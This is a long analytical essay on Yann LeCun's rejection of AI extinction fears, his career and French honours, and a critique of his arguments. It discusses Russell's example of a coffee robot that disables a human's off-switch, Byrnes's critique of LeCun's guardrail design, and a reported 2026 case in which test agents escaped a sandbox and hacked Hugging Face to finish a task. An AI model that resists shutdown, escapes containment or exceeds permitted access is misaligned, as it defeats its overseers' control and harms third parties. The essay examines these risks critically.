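# Yann LeCun's rejection of AI extinction fears and its influence on French expert opinion

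## Who Yann LeCun is, and what it would mean for him to have influenced France

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern artificial intelligence. He is also among the best-known researchers who think that AI will not destroy humanity. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to found its AI laboratory, and later became the company's chief AI scientist. He left at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a company headquartered in Paris, and is its executive chairman.

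LeCun rejects the fear of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but, for instance, never regain control of the machines that run their affairs. Most worries about AI fall outside this definition. A biased hiring program, a flood of forged videos or the loss of a million jobs may be very bad, but humanity could recover from any of them. A risk sceptic, someone who thinks existential risk from AI is negligible or not worth policy attention, may therefore still be alarmed about AI in other ways. French experts often are, which makes it easy to miscount them.

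The disagreement is older than ChatGPT, but in 2023 it became a public split among the founders of the field. On 30 May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal signed it, but LeCun did not. The three had about an equal claim to understand these systems. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and newspapers often call them the godfathers of AI.

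LeCun told *Wired* that "there's no question that machines will eventually be smarter than humans", in an interview that Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Yann LeCun* quotes. Very roughly, he thinks this is further off than people alarmed about AI suppose, and that smarter machines will have no drive to dominate anyone unless people build it in.

### A Paris doctorate and an American career

LeCun grew up near Paris, earned a diploma from ESIEE, a Paris engineering school, in 1983, and finished a doctorate in computer science at the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie in 1987. He then left France, spending a year in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton before joining Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in New Jersey in 1988.

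There he developed the convolutional neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Training it means showing it examples and slightly adjusting every weight to reduce the error. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, an arrangement LeCun borrowed from the visual cortex of mammals. This lets early layers detect edges and later ones combine them into motifs and then objects. By the late 1990s, a cheque reader built this way was handling 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques written in the United States. That figure is LeCun's own, from an essay in the Collège de France's *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), a press kit for a lecture course he gave in Paris.

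Most researchers dropped neural networks anyway, for a period that LeCun dates from about 1997 to 2012. In 2003 he moved to New York University, and he, Hinton and Bengio began a programme to revive the method, partly with money from the Canadian research foundation CIFAR. He sometimes calls it the "deep learning conspiracy". The programme succeeded. In 2012 Hinton's team won a major image-recognition contest with a convolutional network, most vision laboratories adopted the method almost at once, and the internet companies started hiring researchers in the field. Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013, and he kept his New York professorship.

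The laboratory he founded, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), opened a site in Paris in 2015. The site probably matters more to his influence in France than any of his prizes, because a laboratory hires people and decides what they work on. By early 2016, several teams at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, were working with FAIR Paris on images, language and computing infrastructure, according to Inria's section of the Collège de France press kit. Some FAIR Paris researchers later founded AI companies in France.

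LeCun's present company, AMI Labs, is more French than his last one. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he was raising money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion and had chosen Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health start-up Nabla, as chief executive. The round closed in March 2026, raising $1.03 billion. AMI Labs builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change after an action. LeCun offers them as the alternative to large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that President Emmanuel Macron promised to "do everything to ensure [LeCun] succeeds from France". LeCun still lives in New York and has spent his whole working life in North America, so any effect he has had on French colleagues has come largely from abroad.

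The change of employer also affects how to read his views. Until late 2025 he spoke as a senior employee of a company with billions invested in AI. He now chairs AMI Labs, which tells investors that its competitors have taken the wrong approach. Neither interest makes him wrong. He had published his doubts about extinction by 2016, so AMI Labs cannot have caused them, but he already worked at Facebook by then, so the timing does not rule out Facebook's influence.

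### His standing in French science

The Collège de France is a public institution in Paris whose professors give lectures open to anyone, without enrolment, examinations or degrees. In 2009 it and Inria created a chair in computer science, with a new holder each year. LeCun held it for 2015–2016, after Gérard Berry, Martín Abadi, Serge Abiteboul, Bernard Chazelle, Nicholas Ayache and Marie-Paule Cani. He gave his inaugural lecture on 4 February 2016, followed by eight Friday lectures that the Collège put online. These began with an introduction to deep learning on 12 February and ended with unsupervised learning on 15 April.

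Such a chair gives a scientist an audience and a kind of recognition that the subject is established. Inria's leaders described its creation as the entry of computing into the Collège as a discipline in its own right. The chair does not come with tenure, and somebody else takes over at the end of the year. The title can outlast the appointment, though. In *Yann Le Cun, French researcher, receives the prestigious Turing Award* (2019), Campus France, the public agency that promotes French higher education abroad, still described him as holding an annual chair at the Collège three years after his had ended.

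The chair also matters because LeCun used it to publish his opinion on extinction in French. His essay in the press kit ends with a section called "Should we be afraid of AI?", which begins with the claim that AI will not eliminate humanity on its own initiative. He went on to say that it could serve a few people at the expense of the many, and that it would displace jobs, which he considered a political problem. From February 2016, then, French researchers could read LeCun's view in about as respectable a source as the country has, though this doesn't show how many did.

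The Académie des sciences elected LeCun in the round it opened in 2021. On 11 January 2022, it announced him as one of sixteen new foreign associates, a category it caps at 150 people (Académie des sciences, 2022). He is on the list although he is French by birth and citizenship, and so is the physicist Anne L'Huillier, another French scientist with a career abroad. International biographies, such as the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*, tend to shorten the title to "member".

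Election to the Académie is hard to get and lasts for life. Candidates can't apply, so existing members nominate them. The members' sections then vote on a shortlist, a multidisciplinary committee ranks the candidates, and the whole Académie votes in closed session, where the winner needs an absolute majority. The President of the Republic ratifies the result. An associate gains recognition from his peers and a place in a body that advises public authorities, which in principle gives him influence if he takes part in its work.

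Of LeCun's honours, the Légion d'honneur is the one biographies most often misdate, usually to 2023, the year Macron decorated him. The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 31 décembre 2019 portant élévation aux dignités de grand’croix* (2020), the official gazette's record of that New Year's honours, already lists him among the new knights, with 32 years of service, as vice-president and chief AI scientist of "a social network". There are two dates because rank in the order runs only from the day of reception. He is on the economy ministry's list, with company heads and the chef Philippe Etchebest, while Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, is on the research ministry's.

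The Légion is France's highest decoration, but it gives its holder no money or office. It is also much less exclusive than the Académie. Neuroethics Canada's *Dr. Hervé Chneiweiss awarded the Chevalier de la Légion d'Honneur* reports that the Légion has about 92,000 members, including 487 from the January 2020 list.

LeCun chairs the scientific council that sets the direction of research at his old school, ESIEE Paris. This is the least famous of his French titles, but it may carry the most practical authority. The school made him an honorary professor in 2024. He also sat on the AI Commission, a fifteen-member body that advised the French government from September 2023 to March 2024.

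### Why prestige does not settle the matter

French experts didn't necessarily get their views on AI extinction from Yann LeCun just because he is France's most decorated AI researcher and many of them seem to agree with him that the extinction talk is nonsense. There are several problems with that inference.

Experts who fear that AI could cause extinction also have prestige. Bengio was born in Paris, speaks French, and has the same Turing Award and Légion d'honneur as LeCun. *Professor Yoshua Bengio appointed Knight of the Legion of Honour by France* (2022), published by Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, reports that the French ambassador to Canada presented him with the insignia in March 2022. ESIEE Paris celebrates LeCun as the second Frenchman to win the Turing Award. The first, Joseph Sifakis, won in 2007 and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If eminence were enough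 to sway opinion, French experts would feel at least as strong a pull towards alarm.

One can answer that LeCun had advantages the other two lacked. Bengio had no laboratory in Paris, and Sifakis made his name by proving that hardware and software behave as specified, a field fairly far from neural networks. That seems partly right, but the argument then rests on laboratories, fields and access to the press rather than on medals.

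The honours recognised LeCun's and Bengio's work on deep learning. The Académie des sciences' *Nouveaux associés étrangers élus en 2021*, the brochure for the new associates' reception, credits LeCun with convolutional networks and better learning algorithms and does not mention the dangers of AI. The decree naming him to the Légion, his election to the Académie and Bengio's decoration all came before the split of 2023. Bengio had not yet made extinction his public cause when he was decorated, so the two medals do not show that France was officially neutral on the question. Prize juries have continued to honour the three men together since they fell out. The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering's *Dr Yann LeCun* names all three among the seven winners for 2025.

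Then there is the United States. LeCun has lived there since 1988 and belongs to its National Academy of Sciences and its National Academy of Engineering, and American AI researchers are loudly divided over existential risk. If his standing could settle the question for a whole country, one would expect to see it there too. (Perhaps the French listen harder to a compatriot. That is possible, but it needs evidence of its own.)

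The honours do show that LeCun had the opportunity to influence French opinion. Students, journalists and ministers in France had good reason to listen to him, and several institutions gave him a platform.

### Three ways it could have happened

If LeCun influenced French experts, then the researchers, company founders and government advisers who work on AI in France would now hold different opinions about existential risk had he kept quiet about it, or had he signed alongside Hinton and Bengio in 2023. Nobody can run that experiment. He could also have had a weaker influence, changing what people say publicly but not what they believe. A famous sceptic can make doubt respectable and alarm slightly embarrassing without changing anyone's mind, and outsiders may mistake the result for a change in belief.

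There are three accounts of how LeCun is connected to French scepticism about AI extinction. On the *origin* account, he created it, because colleagues who would otherwise have worried, or had no opinion, took their view from him. On the *amplification* account, the scepticism already existed and he spread it, by lending it his name and by being the person reporters call. On the *common cause* account, he and other French experts hold the same view for the same independent reasons, and he is the most visible of them. The shared reason might be a mathematical education that makes people impatient with loose speculation, long experience of neural networks failing at simple things, a distaste for grand predictions from California, or a wish to see a French AI industry grow before anyone regulates it. LeCun was himself educated in France, which may have shaped his views before he could influence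 other experts there.

The accounts differ in what one should expect to find.

| | Origin | Amplification | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is sceptical | Mainly people with a tie to LeCun, such as former students, co-authors and FAIR Paris staff | People of all kinds, with an excess among those he reaches | Anyone exposed to the shared reason, whether or not they have met him, including people outside France |
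| When they became so | After he began to argue the point in France | Some well before him, then more of them, and louder, after he speaks | When the shared reason took hold, with no jump after he speaks |
| Whose words they use | His | Older sceptics keep their own arguments, newcomers borrow his | Their own, for the same conclusion |

None of these tests clearly separates the three accounts. In the first row, for example, a researcher who believed that AI might kill everyone would perhaps have hesitated to join a Facebook laboratory under LeCun, and LeCun might have hesitated to hire them. All three accounts are therefore consistent with a high share of sceptics at FAIR Paris. People whose views don't fit their position are more informative, such as someone who worked closely with him and is frightened of AI, or someone in a distant discipline, with no connection to him, who has been dismissive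 for decades.

Timing is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months French AI experts were expected to have an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, so a burst of scepticism in 2023 is weak evidence of LeCun's influence. Statements from before 2016 are much more useful because they predate his Paris lectures, though this cut-off is somewhat imprecise, as the French press was already running profiles of him in 2015.

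Wording is the most promising of the three, since two people can easily reach the same conclusion separately but seldom choose the same odd example. LeCun's 2016 essay in the Collège de France press kit provides a dated sample of his French phrasing for comparison. In it he calls a *Terminator* scenario "immensely improbable". He writes that machines are not yet as intelligent as a rat, that AI will amplify human intelligence, that no single organisation could build intelligent machines in isolation, and that such machines would have no reason to have an instinct for self-preservation unless their designers put one in.

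Some of these are better evidence of LeCun's influence than others. Mentions of *Terminator* are weak evidence because everybody makes them. The point about instincts is also weak, since a thoughtful person could arrive at it alone, and sceptics in other countries have. The rat comparison is better evidence, and a French colleague who used the rat, the amplifier and the missing instincts in a single interview would almost certainly have been listening to LeCun.

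Even then, someone who repeats LeCun's words may not have got the belief from him. A person who had been a sceptic for twenty years might well adopt LeCun's phrasing, and that would be amplification. Evidence for the origin account has to include a change of mind, such as a French researcher who took extinction seriously in 2015, had stopped by 2018, and gave LeCun's reasons for stopping.

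## What LeCun argues, and how the arguments hold up

LeCun has made his case in essays, interviews, slides and many social media posts, usually in reply to someone more worried than he is. He has never written it out as one continuous argument, but together his arguments amount roughly to the following.

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Machines will pursue what people build them to pursue.
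2. Large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. That will take a different design, which nobody has finished, so there is time.
3. Engineers will make the new machines safe gradually, as they build them, in the way they made aircraft safe.
4. If a machine goes wrong anyway, or somebody misuses one, other machines will stop it, provided that many people and organisations have them.
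5. So the chance that AI wipes out humanity is too small to worry about.

LeCun also claims that those who sound the alarm are deluded, belong to something like a cult, or want regulation that protects their own companies. He offers this as an explanation of why so many clever colleagues reject his conclusion, not as a premise of his argument.

The second premise is only about timing. LeCun still expects machines to match humans eventually, as he told Google's James Manyika in their published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). If he is completely right about language models, he has shown only that any danger comes later, and his case against extinction fears still depends on the first and third premises.

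### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce that drive any more than horns do. LeCun had made a similar argument to the BBC some years earlier, saying there would be no *Terminator* because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation.

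As far as emotions go, this is hard to dispute. A chess program can beat every human player without wanting to be world champion. But the main argument for the danger, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on emotions. According to this argument, a capable system will tend to seek resources such as money and computing power, and to stop people switching it off, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal.

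LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, and a long argument followed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument and is probably still the best record of how he answers this objection. After a commenter complained that LeCun had never addressed the point directly, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an example small enough to check by hand.

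Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a probability *p* of getting to the switch first, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better as long as *p* is above 0, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

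LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five reasons, which vary considerably in quality.

One argument was that the robot has no interest in survival after it delivers the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This works once an errand is finished, but not during the errand or for goals that have no natural end, such as keeping a company's computers running.

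He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of the objective. In Russell's simplified world, LeCun is right, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for pressing the button. Pressing now earns 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, any penalty greater than 1, the value of the cup of coffee, is enough. LeCun compared the worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes.

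But Russell's robot has only one harmful option, and its designer knows what it is. A capable robot in a real building could also lock the door, hide, lie about its progress or copy its software elsewhere. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a product before getting it right.

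LeCun next argued that competent designers would include some way of adding safeguards later. This is sensible, but it does not settle the matter. A machine that pursues its present objective has a reason to prevent such a change, just as it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because after either one it would do worse at that objective. Designers would have to make the machine accept correction, and that is a good part of the problem Russell was describing.

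LeCun's remaining two points concern what happens if everything else fails. He wrote that any machine is subject to physics and open to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent than it is. But the virus example also shows that something can kill people without being smarter than them. He also argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for "always", and general language models have since replaced many specialised programs for translating and summarising text. Bengio asked, on Russell's behalf, whether the guard machines might also have faulty objectives. LeCun answered that they would be like police with jurisdiction over machines only, but he did not explain how to make them behave that way.

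The most useful part of the exchange was about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He offered this as an example of people noticing a bad objective and fixing it. Russell took it as proof of his own point, since a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right about Facebook, but it is unclear whether people could also correct the first serious mistake with a much more capable system, or whether that mistake would leave them unable to correct anything.

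LeCun thought this kind of accident could not be existential, because "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Many people consider it a near-existential threat, and nobody set out to cause it. I think Russell had the better argument, at least against a claim that allows no exceptions.

Bengio, who was mediating, suspected that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. That difference is larger than it sounds, because no aviation authority would license an aircraft with a one in a thousand chance of disaster, and the same chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths.

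By the end of the debate, LeCun had listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to teach it the finer points. He disagreed only about how likely someone was to accidentally build a machine with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody could modify. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher writing as TurnTrout, criticised everyone involved for not arguing about that likelihood, specifically how probable it is, given plausible beliefs about a machine's objectives, that seeking power is its best strategy or that training produces such behaviour. Russell had shown that it can happen and LeCun that it need not, but neither offered a way to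 estimate how often it would.

### The agents that got out

An incident in July 2026 bears on the coffee robot. OpenAI was testing some of its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a program can reach. According to Jeong (2026), in *목표 달성 위해 해킹 감행한 AI…샌드박스마저 뚫었다*, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to achieve the test's goal, using means the developers had not permitted.

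LeCun discussed this and similar incidents in an interview with *Fortune*, published on 1 October (Forlini, 2026). The headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, merges two separate answers. LeCun said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and his "zero concerns" were about the recent incidents. He called those "totally preventable" and blamed human oversight and system design, saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

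He may well be right about the sandboxes. A better one might have contained the agents, and a break-in at a software company falls far short of extinction. The agents also showed no sign of wanting anything for themselves, which fits his first premise.

LeCun's description of the incident fits Russell's argument at least as well, though. He describes a machine that does what people asked, has no ambitions of its own, and breaks into somebody else's computers because that is a way of finishing the job. This is close to what Russell predicted, and the machine behaves much like his coffee robot. The description also fits poorly with what LeCun wrote in 2019, when he dismissed the danger as a fantasy because nobody would be stupid enough to build powerful machines without proper safeguards. In 2026 he told *Fortune* that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

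Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, and had given it as one of the main reasons why AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree about the labs but draw opposite conclusions. LeCun finds a preventable accident reassuring, which makes sense if the labs will prevent the next one and if sandboxes improve faster than the machines' ability to escape them. He has given reasons to think the labs could do this, but whether they will depends on their competence, which he seems to doubt.

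### What language models can't do

LeCun set out a three-part case against large language models to Manyika. A language model can predict the next word because the number of words is finite, so it can assign each one a probability. But no system can predict every detail of the next frame of a video of the physical world, and trying to do so teaches it very little. A useful system has to find an abstract description that leaves out what it cannot predict, just as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than its individual molecules.

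The second part is that a pure language model does not plan. It produces one word after another without searching for the output that would best achieve some aim. It also needs further training on the questions people will ask, and there are infinitely many of them. So a system that seems brilliant can fail on a trivial question because nobody trained it for that version of it.

The obvious reply is that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is on its way. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) also reports LeCun's response that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence).

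LeCun had allowed for such results a month earlier. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that present AI only replays the knowledge humans have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as Park (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. According to a Chinese account of the same event, Ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), he explained that next-word prediction does well where sequences are predictable, as in programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. As a further reason, he had told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can evaluate its own work and learn from the result without waiting for a human.

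That is a good explanation, and it makes a stronger case for his position than the joke about driving does. An AI trying to take over the world would have no equivalent of a proof checker. It would have to follow a long plan in a messy environment, among unpredictable people, and excellence at tasks with instant, reliable feedback may not transfer to that. If LeCun is right about this, the mathematical results of 2026 are less alarming than they look.

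Still, this exception weakens his argument. The agents used software to get out of their sandbox. AI research is also largely mathematics and programming, so machines that excel at both could help people find the missing design sooner, and then the second premise leaves less time than he supposes. Nor is it obvious that the tests he prefers measure danger. In Seoul he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that drives itself anywhere in all conditions, and that robots can't do the household chores a ten-year-old manages without training. This is true, but people can be dangerous without being able to drive, and a machine with money and an internet connection could pay someone to drive for it.

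LeCun's definition of a language model also makes his prediction about such models hard to test. He told Manyika that some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". That description is fair, but if a system built around a language model reaches human-level ability, he can attribute that to the other components. What the system is called makes no difference to the question of extinction.

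### Objective-driven AI and the jet engine

LeCun supports only his third premise with a technical proposal, a design he calls objective-driven AI. He laid it out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2023), a set of slides for a talk, lists the main parts: a perception module, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the others for each task.

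1. The perception module estimates the present state of the world from cameras, text or other inputs.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow the first action, then the state that would follow the second, and so on to the end of the plan.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states. One part of the score, the task cost, measures how far they are from the goal. Another part, the guardrail cost, goes up when a state breaks a safety rule.
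5. The actor changes the plan to lower the sum of the two costs, and repeats this until it can't find anything better. Then the machine acts, looks at what happened and plans again.

For a state *s* and an action *a*, the world model gives the next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). The actor looks for the actions that minimise the total of *C*(task) + *C*(guardrail) over all the predicted states. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes every module as differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in one part would affect the cost. In the fifth step, it can use that calculation to adjust the plan to lower the cost, rather than relying on blind trial and error, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network.

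The attraction is that the guardrails apply to every decision. A language model behaves well because its makers trained it on examples of good behaviour, and a user can sometimes get round that training with a cleverly worded request. In Seoul LeCun conceded that this further training, known as fine-tuning, can't fully constrain a language model, and argued that objective-driven systems would check safety before acting, according to Jinrongjie's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report. (Park's report has him making the more cheerful point that fine-tuning can stop models from giving dangerous answers. Presumably he thinks that it works most of the time.)

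In an example with invented numbers, the coffee robot can take a short route through a crowded corridor or a longer route around it. The short route has a task cost of 2, but the world model predicts that the robot will scald someone there, so the guardrail adds 50. The long route has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is 5 rather than 52. It behaves well even though nobody has trained it on crowded corridors.

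If the world model wrongly predicts that the crowd will step aside, the guardrail cost of the short route drops to zero and the total to 2, so the robot walks into people even though its safety rule works as designed. The guardrail also fails to protect people if the model is right but the cost is wrong, because the designer penalised collisions and forgot about hot liquid. A subtler failure comes from the feature LeCun likes best, which is that his world models make predictions in an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail. A guardrail can only penalise what the description includes, so a rule about the cup's lid has no effect if the description omits the lid.

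Such errors don't simply average out, because the actor compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It will therefore favour plans whose cost the machine has underestimated, and an actor that searches better will find more of them.

Kim (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reported that Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, told an audience in Seoul in October about a study in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks. The figure is respectable for a young technology and does not measure how well guardrails hold. But it suggests that the models' predictions, on which the safety scheme relies, are still some way from dependable.

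Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the fullest criticism of the design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He concentrates on the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of the cost module that acts as the machine's innate drives. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as ingredients. Byrnes points out that each of these gives a machine a reason to want power over its own situation. A machine that dislikes a flat battery, for instance, has a motive for making sure that no human can refuse to recharge it. So LeCun's own design includes, in modest form, the drives that he had told the BBC nobody would build into robots.

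The paper also mentions social drives, such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant, but only in a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they might work. He imagines people labelling video clips for joy, praise and pain, and engineers training a network on those labels to judge the machine's actions. Such a network might give its highest score to a room full of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine for keeping it running. The machine would be searching for whatever scores best, including situations unlike anything in the training clips. Byrnes accepts that some mechanism for kindness must exist, since human brains manage it, but he says that nobody knows how to write it down and that people should find out before building the rest of the machine.

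I think this is the most serious objection to LeCun's position, because it doesn't depend on language models. If he is right that they are a dead end, some of the present safety comes from their limitations, which his company is working to remove. A machine with a good world model and an efficient planner is the kind Russell's argument was about.

LeCun has also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how to protect a machine's objectives. In the 2019 debate he insisted that people must be able to update them, and he thought machines would be easier to control than humans because we can modify their objectives directly. In the 2022 paper, which Byrnes quotes, he writes that the intrinsic cost, the machine's built-in objective, "must be immutable" and closed to outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Both requirements are reasonable, since an objective is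 unsafe if the machine or an intruder can alter it, but its designers' mistakes are permanent if nobody can. The designers could try to lock the objective while the machine runs and revise it between runs, but they would then need a machine that doesn't resist the revision.

LeCun usually answers such worries by saying that engineers will solve the problem. He told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. In Seoul he went further and said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than making jets. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no machine with superpowers will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He admitted that building the safety checks isn't simple but maintained that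 it is a solvable engineering problem.

This argument has considerable merit. Most technologies did become safe by trial and correction, and nobody can design brakes in detail for a vehicle that doesn't exist. But aviation became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage of early aircraft, and regulators then forced manufacturers to act on what they found. Trial and correction works only if people survive the failures and can recognize them as failures. An engine cannot detect that it is being tested, but a machine that models the consequences of its actions might behave differently under test if doing so served its objective.

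Gradual progress helps if people use the time, but it can also hide the point at which a system becomes too capable for its safeguards. Bengio made a similar argument in 2019. He wrote that as machines and organisations become more powerful, they get better at exploiting gaps in the rules and each gap can do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

### Many machines in many hands

LeCun believes that AI is safer if many people can inspect, use and modify it. For years he has defended open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, including in a letter supporting open source that he signed with Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI. In June 2026 he said that anyone who blocks an AI because they think it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism. *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) uses the remark in its headline.

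His arguments to Manyika were mostly about science. Researchers who publish let others find their mistakes, while those who work in secret can fool themselves. Hard problems need the whole scientific community, he argued, since "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas". A small team working in secret will therefore not suddenly produce superintelligence, which rules out one of the more frightening safety scenarios. He allowed that one could raise the threshold for publication for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but said that more secrecy means slower progress.

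The claim that openness speeds up research is well supported, and LeCun's own career is decent evidence for it. But faster research makes AI safer only if it advances the safeguards more than the dangers, and someone worried about extinction may want research to slow down.

On computer security, LeCun said in Seoul that AI may in the end favour defenders, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share what they know openly, according to Jinrongjie. This is plausible for banks and governments but less so for a village hospital, and an attacker generally needs to find only one hole while the defender has to close all of them. If something goes wrong with an open model that a million people have downloaded, nobody can recall it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

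A better argument for openness is that the alternative concentrates power. If three companies own the only capable AI systems, everyone else depends on those companies' judgment. Bengio shares this worry, and said in 2019 that we should try to avoid any person, company or AI having too much power. But in the same thread he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single human would unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. Distributing AI widely makes it less likely that one actor dominates, but more likely that some actor does something terrible. Which risk matters more depends on how much damage one person with one AI system could do, and LeCun and Bengio disagree about that.

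The fourth premise also conflicts with the third. Any safety that objective-driven AI has comes from the guardrails in its cost module, and anyone who has the complete system on their own computer can edit that module. So an open objective-driven machine can't have immutable guardrails, only ones its owner chooses to keep. LeCun would have to rely on the other machines to deal with owners who remove them.

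### Deluded, cultish or self-interested

In the rest of the *Fortune* interview, LeCun criticized people. He said that many of those who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has worked extensively on the risks of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that "paranoia" leads its adherents inside the labs to make poor decisions. He called Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's best-known funder.

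In 2023, LeCun had made a different accusation on social media, that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were attempting regulatory capture. This means shaping the rules to serve their own companies, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors and open models.

LeCun's accusations of delusion and of spreading fear to keep out competitors could both be true of someone who sincerely holds a belief that also suits their business. Such people are probably more common than those who are purely deluded or purely calculating. But LeCun also told *Fortune* that when Altman and Amodei say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and bad for the industry. If he is right, a calculating businessman would have little reason to keep saying it.

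Regulatory capture does happen, and large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones. It is also reasonable to look at motives, since a minister who can't judge the technical arguments has to decide which experts to trust and will want to know who pays them. The same test applies to LeCun, given his past and present employers. It gives very little reason to doubt Bengio or Russell, who are professors, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and said that he wanted to speak freely.

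These claims about people don't bear on whether a guardrail will hold. Russell's arithmetic doesn't depend on whether Amodei is deluded or Altman is a cynic, and LeCun might be right about language models even if both men had sound judgment and good motives. But the claims about people have spread further than the claims about machines. The word "deluded" appears in the *Fortune* headline and in the title of Constantin's (2026) follow-up in The Next Web, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Someone who read only the headlines would learn what LeCun thinks of Amodei but nothing about world models.

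### What changed between 2016 and 2026

LeCun's conclusion and first premise have not changed in ten years. Both appear in the 2016 essay from his Paris lectures, along with an early form of his case for openness. He has also remained optimistic about engineering.

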